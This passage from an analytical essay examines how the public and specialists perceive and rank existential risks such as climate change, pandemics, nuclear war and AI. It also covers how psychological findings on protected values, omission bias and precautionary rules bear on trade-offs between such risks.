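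Availability can make concern swing from too low to too high. People who learn from experience tend to underweight rare events, but Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, adds that they overweight a rare event that has just happened, because they give recent events the most weight. Memory can also reflect what people already believe. Weber describes Illinois farmers who tried to recall the weather of seven past growing seasons. Those who believed the climate was changing remembered a trend, those who believed it was stable remembered none, and both groups made about equally large errors.

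According to Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, the journalist Bryan Walsh argues in *End Times* that existential risks feel unreal because nobody has experienced one. That would explain why people neglect such risks in general, while memories of smaller, similar events would explain why they neglect some more than others. People can recall COVID-19, Hiroshima and recent heatwaves when they think about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but they have no comparable memory of an AI takeover.

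Slovic's finding that unfamiliar hazards look riskier is compatible with availability, because a hazard can be unfamiliar in his sense even when people often think about it. In early 2020, the coronavirus was constantly in the news, but almost nobody understood it. Nuclear power was also easy to bring to mind and poorly understood. If people hardly think about a hazard, its strangeness gives them no reason to fear it.

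### How the public and the specialists rank the risks

One of the few direct rankings comes from *Existential risks*, an undergraduate project by Imogen Gaskell at the University of York. In June 2022, she asked 150 people, mostly young and living in Europe, to rank eleven existential risks from most to least worrying. She compared the result with the probabilities in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). The table leaves out three broad categories, such as "unforeseen" human-made risks.

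| Risk | Rank by worry (of 11) | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 5 | 1 in 30 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Unaligned AI | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Stellar explosion | 11 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

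Gaskell's copy of Ord's list gives supervolcanoes as 1 in a million, but his published figure is 1 in 10,000. Correcting this does not change her main result, a correlation of 0.11 between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Much of the disagreement comes from AI, and the correlation rises to 0.33 without it. With so few risks to compare, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero or rules out moderate agreement.

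The pandemic rows fit the availability explanation best. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is over 300 times as likely as a natural one to cause an existential catastrophe, but Gaskell's participants worried slightly more about the natural kind, which most people believed they had just lived through. Gaskell also suggests that experience influenced the ranking, since she ran the survey during the COVID-19 pandemic and a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She did not test this, and a survey in a quieter year might have produced a different order.

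However, people's worry can differ from their estimates of probability. Someone who agrees with every number in Ord's list might still worry more about climate change than about AI because climate change is already doing harm. Gaskell also asked people to rank the risks by importance, and the order was nearly the same as for worry, but "importance" could mean how bad a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is. If the risks are all small, ease of control matters most for dividing a budget, but when she asked which risks were easiest to control, people disagreed so much that the average ranks ran only from 5.4 to 6.5.

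How concerned people seem about extinction depends on what a survey asks. In Coleman's surveys, Americans gave extinction this century a fairly high probability (a median of 5%) but a low priority. Coleman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants thought extinction would happen within 100 years. That need not conflict with the 5% estimate, since someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century should still expect it to come later, if at all.

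In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked people in the United States whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be. Participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential catastrophes than immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and thought the catastrophes less likely. But they rated the impact of both about equally. If they took the question literally, they judged that a catastrophe for humanity would matter about as much as present-day harms, which looks like the scope insensitivity in the bird survey. The 1-to-10 scale may be partly responsible, because anyone who gives a serious present harm a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

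Coleman's surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2024, and Hoes and Gilardi finished their fieldwork in June 2024. These results are therefore better evidence of how people answer such questions than of how worried the public is about AI in 2026.

### How far the specialists agree

Ord's list is one person's judgement, so a public ranking that differs from it may still match expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a broader comparison. Participants estimated the probability that each hazard would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. They also estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimates were as follows.

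| Hazard | Extinction: specialists in the field | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Both groups put AI first, far above where Gaskell's participants put it. They disagreed about which risk came second and how far apart the risks were. The specialists thought AI three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while the superforecasters thought it 38 times as likely. Each specialist figure comes from people who work on that hazard, so if one field attracts more pessimists than another, the specialists' ranking partly reflects that difference.

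The order changes again for the lesser catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing it and AI about 2%, while specialists gave nuclear war 8% and AI 12%. A member of the public who fears nuclear war more than AI agrees with the superforecasters about which is more likely to cause that many deaths, but disagrees with both groups about which is more likely to cause extinction. Gaskell's survey defined existential risks as those that could "permanently destroy human civilisation", but participants may well have pictured something closer to the tournament's lesser catastrophe.

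### Whether one fear crowds out another

If people had only a limited capacity for worry, a campaign about one existential risk would reduce concern about the others. The psychologist Elke Weber called this idea the "finite pool of worry". In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), she thought that vivid simulations might get people to take global warming seriously, but warned that more concern about warming could mean less concern about other relevant risks.

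*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) summarises the early evidence that people have a limited stock of worry. Argentine farmers who were more concerned about climate change were less concerned about politics. Concern about climate change also seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008. After Japan's 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster, people worried more about some threats and less about others. However, all of this could have happened without a limited stock of worry. In Britain, for example, people came to doubt that climate change was real or serious, and they may have had other reasons for doubting it, such as not wanting to pay for climate policies in a recession.

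COVID-19 was a much stronger test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Ratings on the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% still called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33% for COVID-19.

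People did talk about climate change less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, so adding them can't by itself explain a fall of more than half. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers suggest that attention is finite but worry may not be.

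That distinction fits most, but not all, of the evidence. Evensen and colleagues asked about seriousness rather than feelings, and large climate protests between their two surveys could have hidden a decline. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a Norwegian study that found a small drop in climate concern during the pandemic. They also cite an experiment in which Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's worries, calls the evidence mixed.

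Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own survey suggests the opposite. In autumn 2023, their interviewers phoned 2,014 people in Ukraine. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The researchers suggest that surviving one disaster makes others easier to imagine. But they surveyed people only once, and anxious people may give high answers to both questions, which would produce this pattern even if each person had a fixed amount of worry to divide.

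### Whether talk of AI extinction hides present harms

The most direct test of how dread and familiarity affect attention to an existential risk comes from a dispute about AI. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A *Washington Post* article quoted critics who accused those worried about extinction of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe and ignoring many others.

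Hoes and Gilardi tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

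The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The only evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the estimate was an increase of 0.11 points. Judging by the reported p-value, a drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the third experiment, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, at least in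 the United States.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the critics' complaint, which was largely about public attention and political effort. Participants can rate both problems as very serious, but news space and legislative time are limited. If Sisco and colleagues are right that attention is the scarce resource, talk of extinction could displace other subjects from the news without changing anyone's ratings. It could also help both causes by drawing attention to AI as a whole. Testing this would require tracking news coverage, spending and laws over time.

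### When dread is a reason

Slovic argued that the public's dread reflected a richer idea of risk than the specialists had, one that included legitimate concerns expert assessments usually left out. People can reasonably object more to a danger that someone else imposes than to one they choose, or want more protection from a danger they can't control. On this view, two people who agree that nuclear power kills few people in a typical year can still disagree about whether it is risky without either having the facts wrong.

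The argument is particularly strong for hazards that could kill very many people. Suppose one hazard kills 50,000 people every year, while another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion. In almost every year, the second kills nobody, so death records would show no risk from it. But its expected toll is 80,000 lives a year, and killing everyone would also end humanity's future. Someone who dreads the second hazard more is closer to the truth than a specialist who relies on the records.

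Dread is less help in choosing between two existential risks. Any extinction would kill everyone, so the number of deaths can't justify fearing one cause more than another. A good probability estimate already reflects how hard a hazard is to stop, so adding dread for lack of control would count the same fact twice. Consent does distinguish the risks, because governments and companies create the risks from nuclear weapons and AI, whereas an asteroid is a natural hazard. That is a good reason to make those who create a risk pay to reduce it. Whether an extinction is also worse when someone imposed the risk is a moral question that can't be settled by estimating probabilities.

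Unfamiliarity can also be a good reason to give a risk more attention. When scientists understand a hazard poorly, their estimates are more likely to rest on a flawed argument, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed that the chance of such a flaw can outweigh a very small calculated risk. This supports some extra caution about new technologies compared with asteroids, whose frequency astronomers can estimate from craters and telescope surveys.

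None of these reasons explains why Gaskell's participants put AI tenth. A system beyond human control, which most people never agreed to and specialists do not fully understand, has nearly every feature that Slovic associated with dread and unfamiliarity. Participants may have thought such a system improbable, as those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did two years later. That would be a disagreement about the facts, and the superforecasters' low estimates offer them some support. Or they may hardly have thought about it, which would make the ranking a matter of availability. We can't tell which from a ranking by worry. Researchers would have to ask the same people how likely they think each catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how often they had thought about it before the survey.

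## Why people refuse to trade one grave risk for another

Suppose a plan to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would lower total existential risk, even after counting the added danger of nuclear war. Someone could accept that calculation and still oppose the plan because they believe nobody should make nuclear war more likely, whatever the benefit, so better estimates would not change their mind.

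Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. They proposed that these "protected values" come from rules about what a person may do, more than from judgements about which outcomes are best. According to Lim and Baron, they asked people about buying the last share in a company that did something objectionable, when another buyer would take it at the same price if they refused. People with a protected value still tended to think buying the share was wrong, even though refusing would achieve nothing.

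Lim and Baron surveyed students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and found that protected values had much the same features in all three countries. Students who held one tended to say that the size of a violation made no difference and that there was no need to trade the value for anything. Violations also made them angry. Lim and Baron concluded that these answers were not just posturing or a sign of strong feeling.

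### Taboo trades and tragic trades

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) use "sacred value" for much the same thing, and distinguish two kinds of trade. A taboo trade sets something sacred against something secular, such as a life against money. A tragic trade sets two sacred things against each other, such as one life against another.

By these definitions, choosing which of two existential risks to reduce is a tragic trade, because human survival is at stake on both sides. Accepting a risk of extinction for money or economic growth is a taboo trade. Some economists openly calculate taboo trades. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what share of its consumption a society should be willing to give up to avoid extinction caused by AI. In one scenario, where extinction would come after 100 years, a patient planner would give up a large share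 to prevent it, but a planner who discounts the future at 5% a year would give up less than 35%.

Tetlock and colleagues expected people to get angrier the longer a decision-maker spent weighing money against a life, even if he saved the life in the end. But if he was weighing one life against another, they expected people to approve of long thought because it shows respect for both lives.

To test this, they had 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two desperately ill boys, one of them named Johnny. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a transplant to save Johnny, or spend the money on things such as equipment and doctors' salaries. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and took a long time. He then either saved Johnny or didn't, which made eight versions. Participants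 rated the decision on several seven-point scales, such as how immoral and how disgusting it was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a measure of outrage.

| Robert's decision | Outrage: money against a life | Outrage: one life against another |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and quick | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Difficult and slow | 4.48 | 3.18 |
| Saved Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Did not save Johnny | 5.41 | 3.81 |

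As predicted, slow deliberation made people angrier about the taboo trade, between a life and money, and less angry about the tragic trade, between two lives. Outrage was lowest (1.51) when Robert immediately chose to save Johnny rather than the money. It rose to about 3.4 when he deliberated at length before making the same choice.

People who read a taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues see this as "moral cleansing", an attempt to make up for having considered something indecent. They acknowledge that the story may instead have convinced people that hospitals needed more help.

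In the experiment, Robert always took longer when he found the choice harder, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Participants may have objected to his being tempted by the money, however long he took. The two boys' lives were also equally valuable, so there was no obvious answer that Robert should have seen at once. But one existential risk may be far cheaper to reduce than another, in which case public approval of long deliberation would reward needless delay.

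Which trades are taboo also depends on who is judging. In another of their experiments, student activists reacted to deals such as selling votes, organs or adoption rights. Socialists, liberals and conservatives were outraged, but the libertarians (only 12 people) hardly minded. Economists used to putting a price on deaths may be unprepared for the anger that putting a price on extinction could provoke.

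People's reactions also depend on how a trade is described. Robert's million dollars could have bought equipment that saved other patients, and if the story had mentioned those patients, the same choice would have been tragic. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade once someone describes it as routine or tragic. A finance minister who cuts pandemic research "to save money" will probably face more anger than one who cuts it "to pay for hospitals", even if the budgets are identical. The second description may be more honest, because money always has other uses, but a minister could also use it to excuse a bad decision.

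Nobody seems to have tested protected values, or these two kinds of trade, on human extinction, so applying them to existential risks is an inference. Coleman's surveys even suggest that people do not treat human survival as a protected value, because if they gave it absolute priority, they would have made preventing extinction the top priority at a lower probability. However, those questions were about preventing extinction, and protected values mostly concern acts that cause harm. The same respondents might have been furious at a company that raised the risk slightly to make a profit.

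### Harm by action and harm by inaction

A standard question in this research describes a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, explain that some people would keep the dam closed because they don't want to cause the loss of even one species. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting.

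In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 63 people eight questions about actions that would prevent some harm but cause other harm. In one, a vaccination programme would save 1,000 children from a disease but kill 100 others. People with more protected values, meaning values they refuse to trade off, accepted less harm from acting, although the relationship was modest (a correlation of magnitude 0.35).

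Omission bias could block many measures that lower one existential risk by raising another. Suppose someone will cause one unit of harm only if doing so prevents at least ten. That person would reject a plan that cuts the chance of an asteroid catastrophe by 10 in a million but raises the chance of an equally bad nuclear one by 2 in a million, even though the total risk would fall by 8 in a million. The planners would share the blame for a nuclear war that their programme made possible, whereas nobody would have caused an asteroid strike.

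But protected values do not always make people reluctant to act. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) gave people choices about the environment and found that those with protected values tended to prefer action. They more often felt a duty to act than a duty not to. Someone who regards human survival as sacred might likewise feel obliged to stop an approaching asteroid.

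Bartels and Medin found that the way a question is asked can reverse the result. They gave 74 students three problems, including the dam. Half the students named the largest loss they would accept. The others said whether they would accept each of a series of losses, which for the dam were 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species. Students with more protected values accepted less harm from acting when they named their own limit (a correlation of −0.57), but more when they answered the series (0.38).

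Bartels and Medin suggest that asking for a limit makes people think about whether the act is wrong, while a series of amounts implies that some trade is acceptable and makes them think about how many species survive. People who care most about fish then try hardest to save as many as possible. The groups were small, and Bartels and Medin note a weakness in their measure. A student who would sacrifice 18 species to save 20 counts as highly sensitive to quantity, but may simply prefer acting regardless of the numbers. Still, the reversal means we can't predict whether someone will accept a trade between two existential risks just from knowing they hold human survival sacred.

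### The appeal of removing a risk entirely

Refusing to accept any amount of a risk can also distort how people divide money between risks. People with zero-risk bias prefer to eliminate a small risk completely, even when the same money would reduce a larger risk by more.

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, tested this in a postal survey answered by more than 400 legislators, judges, company executives, economists, environmentalists and experts on waste policy. One question described two cities where leaking landfills caused cancer, and respondents ranked three ways of spending limited funds.

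| Plan | Cases left in the larger city (8 a year now) | Cases left in the smaller city (4 a year now) | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up both sites partially | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's site completely | 6 (version 1) or 7 (version 2) | 0 | 6 or 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In version 1, where all three plans prevented six cases, 18% ranked the complete clean-up above the other two. In version 2, where it prevented one case fewer, 42% did not rank it last. Baron and colleagues count both groups as showing zero-risk bias, but neither figure measures how many people would accept more cases of cancer to eliminate a risk completely. The 18% gave up nothing, because the plans were equally effective. The 42% includes people who ranked the complete clean-up second, some of whom may have answered carelessly (someone who ranked the plans at random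 would not put it last two-thirds of the time). The best evidence is the 11% who ranked it first in version 2, accepting an extra case of cancer each year to get one site completely clean.

Even that choice could be reasonable, because a completely clean site may need no further monitoring and its neighbours can stop worrying, although the question mentioned neither benefit. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least often. Only about 9% of the legislators who received the questionnaire returned it, so their answers may not represent legislators in general.

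Probability weighting could produce a similar preference, because under Prelec's formula eliminating a 0.01% risk seems almost as valuable as halving a 1% risk. But the landfill question gave numbers of cancer cases instead of probabilities, so people may prefer zero even when there are no small probabilities for them to misjudge.

Few existential risks can be eliminated, so zero-risk bias would probably matter most when a plan only appears to eliminate one. An agency might prefer to "solve" a narrow part of a problem instead of making a larger but incomplete improvement elsewhere. In the formula for total existential risk, removing the last percentage point of a small risk has no special value.

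In the same survey, 51% of respondents preferred to make a company clean up its own harmless waste rather than have it spend the same money on a dangerous site left by a company that had closed. Baron and colleagues note that this preference is built into the law, possibly for good reason. Making polluters pay gives them a reason to be careful, but tying the money to their own waste can leave a greater danger in place.

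### How firm the refusals are

Baron and Leshner found that people gave up many of their protected values when challenged. In the experiment that included the vaccination question, they asked participants to imagine a benefit great enough to justify an act they might have called unacceptable. Among participants who did this for half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items and hardly changed on the others (46% and 47%). People seem to have withdrawn particular refusals without giving up the general habit of refusing. About half of those who thought of an exception still said that no benefit could justify the act.

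Lower probabilities also weakened refusals. In another experiment, 49 people judged whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that would bring benefits but might cause deaths from allergic reactions or drive wild species to extinction. Some said they would accept the wheat only if there was no chance of harm. But when the benefit was certain, these people approved it 43% of the time if the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million and 7.5% of the time if it was 1 in 10. People without such a protected value approved it 86% and 34% of the time, respectively.

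If the loss were literally infinite, the chance of harm should have made no difference, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite value is a coherent idea. Participants may have treated 1 in 10 million as zero, in which case they hadn't really changed their minds. A further experiment makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. It varied both the probability of harm and the amount, from one instance to 125. People with protected values usually claim that the size of a violation doesn't matter, but they responded to the amount about as strongly as people without such values.

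The closest evidence on tragic trades comes from an experiment in which people imagined being president and had to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief, cancer surgery for the poor or the protection of endangered species. When both programmes involved protected values, people prioritised one in 53% of cases and preferred to cut some of each in 35%. The figures for ordinary values were similar (57% and 45%). In two-thirds of the conflicts between protected values, participants did not think it immoral to sacrifice either one. However, they were more likely than with ordinary values to say that such choices can always be avoided (23% against 12%), a belief that would remove the dilemma.

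People who would not accept an existential risk for money may therefore still choose between two such risks, if they believe the trade-off is real. The experiment's main comparison involved only 32 people, and losing a species or a famine programme is different from losing humanity. But the result gives planners good reason to state plainly what would happen under each option.

### When refusing to trade makes sense

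A rule against trading can be useful even if some trades would be worthwhile. Baron and Leshner describe an argument from utilitarian philosophers that people should follow some rules without exception, because they are so bad at recognising when an exception is justified. Most political terrorists, for example, believe they are serving the greater good, and almost all have been wrong. In one of Baron and Leshner's studies, however, participants chose this reason for only 9% of the acts they judged.

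A public refusal can also protect decisions from people who would gain by distorting them. Suppose a regulator lets a company run an extinction risk if the company can show a large enough economic benefit. The company would profit from permission and often knows more about the technology than the regulator does, so it has reason and opportunity to exaggerate the benefit and understate the risk. If the regulator has already said that no profit can justify the risk, exaggerating the benefit gains the company nothing. The company can still understate the risk, so the regulator needs independent evidence about it. Societies have similar rules against selling votes or court verdicts, and philosophers have offered broader defences of absolute priority.

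A problem with treating a value as absolute is that other people can do the same. Baron and Leshner point out that if one person in a survey gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If two groups hold opposite absolute values, no decision can satisfy both. Some negotiators also pretend to have absolute values as a tactic.

Some refusals that look like a failure to compare risks are arithmetically correct. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects to the argument that a new extinction risk is acceptable because humanity already faces larger ones. It roughly estimates the annual chance of extinction by a large asteroid at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, and questions whether the existence of one risk justifies taking another that people could easily avoid. The new risk would add to the total without reducing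 the risk from asteroids, so only a benefit could justify taking it.

The nuclear deflection plan is different because its benefit is a lower asteroid risk. On the higher of those two estimates, a programme that eliminated the asteroid risk would lower the total risk of extinction only if it raised the risk from nuclear war by less than 1 in 100 million a year. Someone could reasonably oppose the plan because they doubt it could meet such a strict limit. That objection is based on the numbers, but a person who refuses to consider them has still chosen to leave the asteroid risk where it is.

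## What goes wrong when every existential risk counts as equally unacceptable

Someone who calls every existential risk unacceptable could mean one of three things. The equal-badness claim is that all existential catastrophes are equally bad, because each would destroy nearly all the value of humanity's future. The no-increase rule is that nobody may ever increase an existential risk, whatever the benefit. The total-risk rule is that reducing total existential risk should come before every other aim. These views lead to different decisions, and a person can hold one without the others.

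The total-risk rule is close to a principle that Bostrom named "maxipok". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes maxipok as the principle that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, based on how large the future could be. By his calculation, which Trammell quotes in *Which World Gets Saved*, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, even on fairly conservative assumptions about how many people will ever live.

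### One measure, three verdicts

Suppose the chance of catastrophe X this century is 5%, the chance of catastrophe Y is 1%, and the two are independent. A proposed measure would change both chances to 2%. Multiplying the chances of survival gives a total existential risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95% today and 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96% with the measure. The total-risk rule favours the measure, but the no-increase rule forbids it because it would double the chance of Y. The equal-badness claim alone doesn't require or forbid anything, but if it is true, total risk is the right quantity to compare.

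The no-increase rule leaves humanity with a risk 50% higher than it could be. It also favors whatever mix of risks people start with. If both chances were already 2%, the rule would forbid a change to 5% for X and 1% for Y, because X would rise. Whether the rule allows a measure also depends on how planners package it. If they combine the measure with another that brings Y back down to 1%, no risk rises and the rule allows the package. A defender could apply the rule only to complete policies, but any complete policy probably raises some existential risk slightly compared with some alternative.

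Now suppose X would destroy only a fraction q of what Y would destroy. The measure lowers the probability of X by three percentage points and raises the probability of Y by one, so it is worth taking only if 3q is more than 1, or q is more than one third.

| How much X destroys compared with Y | Expected loss today | Expected loss with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5.95% | 3.96% |
| A third as much | 2.65% | 2.65% |
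| A tenth as much | 1.50% | 2.20% |

The losses are percentages of what Y would destroy, and include the small chance that both catastrophes happen. If X destroys a tenth as much as Y, the measure raises the expected loss by almost half. Under the total-risk rule, the measure still counts as an improvement, because total risk falls by two points. Following that rule is safe only if existential catastrophes are roughly equally bad, or if the measure doesn't shift risk from milder catastrophes to worse ones.

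### The case for a strict rule

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strict rule only where an action could cause ruin, which they define as harm that can spread through a whole system and never be undone. In those cases, they want anyone who proposes the action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this rule to genetically modified crops, since the plants can spread and interbreed beyond anyone's control. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, because they think its accidents stay local.

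Taleb and colleagues argue, among other things, that risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look reasonable as a one-off, but the same reasoning would justify taking it again. After 7,000 such risks, the chance of ruin is about 50%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

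They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad. They measure harm by how much an event destroys and how long the destruction lasts, so destruction that lasts forever counts as infinite. Even a tiny chance of ruin then outweighs any finite benefit. They add that doubt should make people more cautious. Someone who distrusts climate models has less reason to rule out the worst outcomes, and no improvement in the best case can make up for ruin.

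The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related result, the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). With limited data, scientists can't give the most extreme outcomes a negligible probability. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss has no limit. Suppose each step towards disaster is half as likely as the one before but three times as bad. Each step then adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the last, so the total grows without limit. Under a cost-benefit analysis, society should then pay almost anything for protection.

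A lexical precautionary principle is strict without involving infinity. It ranks options first by their risk of catastrophe and considers other benefits only when the risks are equal, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If planners apply the principle to the sum of all existential risks, it becomes the strictest form of the total-risk rule.

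### Every option carries some risk

If ruin is infinitely bad, the expected loss in the example is infinite with or without the measure, so the calculation can't show that 3.96% is better than 5.95%. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero. They argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so leaving nature alone is a safe alternative. That may be a fair argument against a new crop whose only benefit is cheaper food. It doesn't help with asteroid defences, or with any technology that would reduce another man-made danger, because refusing those also leaves a chance of ruin.

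The infinity is also doubtful. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so an early extinction costs an enormous but finite future.

The repetition argument works without infinity, and it is a good reason not to judge each risk alone. But it sometimes supports raising one risk to lower others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project carries a one-off 1% chance of extinction but would cut the risk from everything else from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. Over a century, the project would reduce the total chance of extinction from 9.5% to 2%. Repeated risks also don't make ruin certain if they shrink fast enough. If humanity faced a 10% risk this century and halved the risk every century after that, it would have an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely.

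The dismal theorem holds only if harm can grow without limit. Weitzman recognised that the expected loss becomes finite once there is a limit on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, but the result then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, describe a similar problem with pandemics, whose death tolls vary so much that the average of past cases may never stabilise. For one such distribution, they report, it takes about 10¹⁴ observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a normal distribution. These are strong reasons to distrust a single confident figure for expected harm, but they don't settle which risk to run when a countermeasure has extreme outcomes of its own. GCRI points out, for example, that injecting particles into the stratosphere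 could reduce the danger from climate change if it works and increase it if it fails.

### Why a threshold doesn't rescue the rule

Under a lexical rule, other benefits matter only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens. A society would have to give up nearly every comfort if doing so lowered its risk of extinction by one in a trillion. The obvious fix is to ignore any risk below some threshold, such as one in a million.

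In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith explain a problem with probability thresholds, using an absolute ban on killing innocent people as their example. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to stop him, but he may be innocent because he may not know what he is doing. Suppose the rule permits the shot if the chance that he is innocent is low enough. With two such skiers on separate slopes, the rule can permit each shot but forbid the pair, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is higher than the chance for either alone. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer argues that lexical rankings in general have trouble with risk.

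Extinction risks add up in the same way. If 1,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a 0.9 in a million chance of ending humanity, each stays below the threshold, but their combined risk is about 0.09%, or 900 times the threshold. A regulator could apply the threshold to the combined risk instead, but it would then have to decide which experiments to allow by comparing their benefits. That seems a sensible way to regulate laboratories, but the lexical rule was meant to prevent weighing benefits against risk.

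### Why several catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be wrong to prevent every catastrophe, even when preventing each one on its own is worth the cost. People who call every catastrophe unacceptable may overlook this and conclude that society should prevent them all.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption (what people have to live on). Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. In the model, money matters more to people when they are poorer. If society faced only one catastrophe, it would sacrifice at most 33% of its consumption to avert it. If it faced both, it would sacrifice as much as 40% to avert one of them, because it would expect to be poorer. Averting each catastrophe therefore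 seems worth the 35% cost.

But society would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%. After giving up 40% to avert one, it would give up only a third of what remains to avert the other, less than the 35% required. The best choice is therefore to avert one and accept the other, which scores −4.62 on the model's welfare scale, compared with −4.73 for averting both and −5 for averting neither.

Starting with the most serious catastrophe and working down the list can also fail. Martin and Pindyck construct an example in which the benefit of averting one catastrophe far exceeds the cost, while the benefit of averting either of two others exceeds the cost only moderately. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. But if it can avert more than one, the best plan is to avert the other two and not the first.

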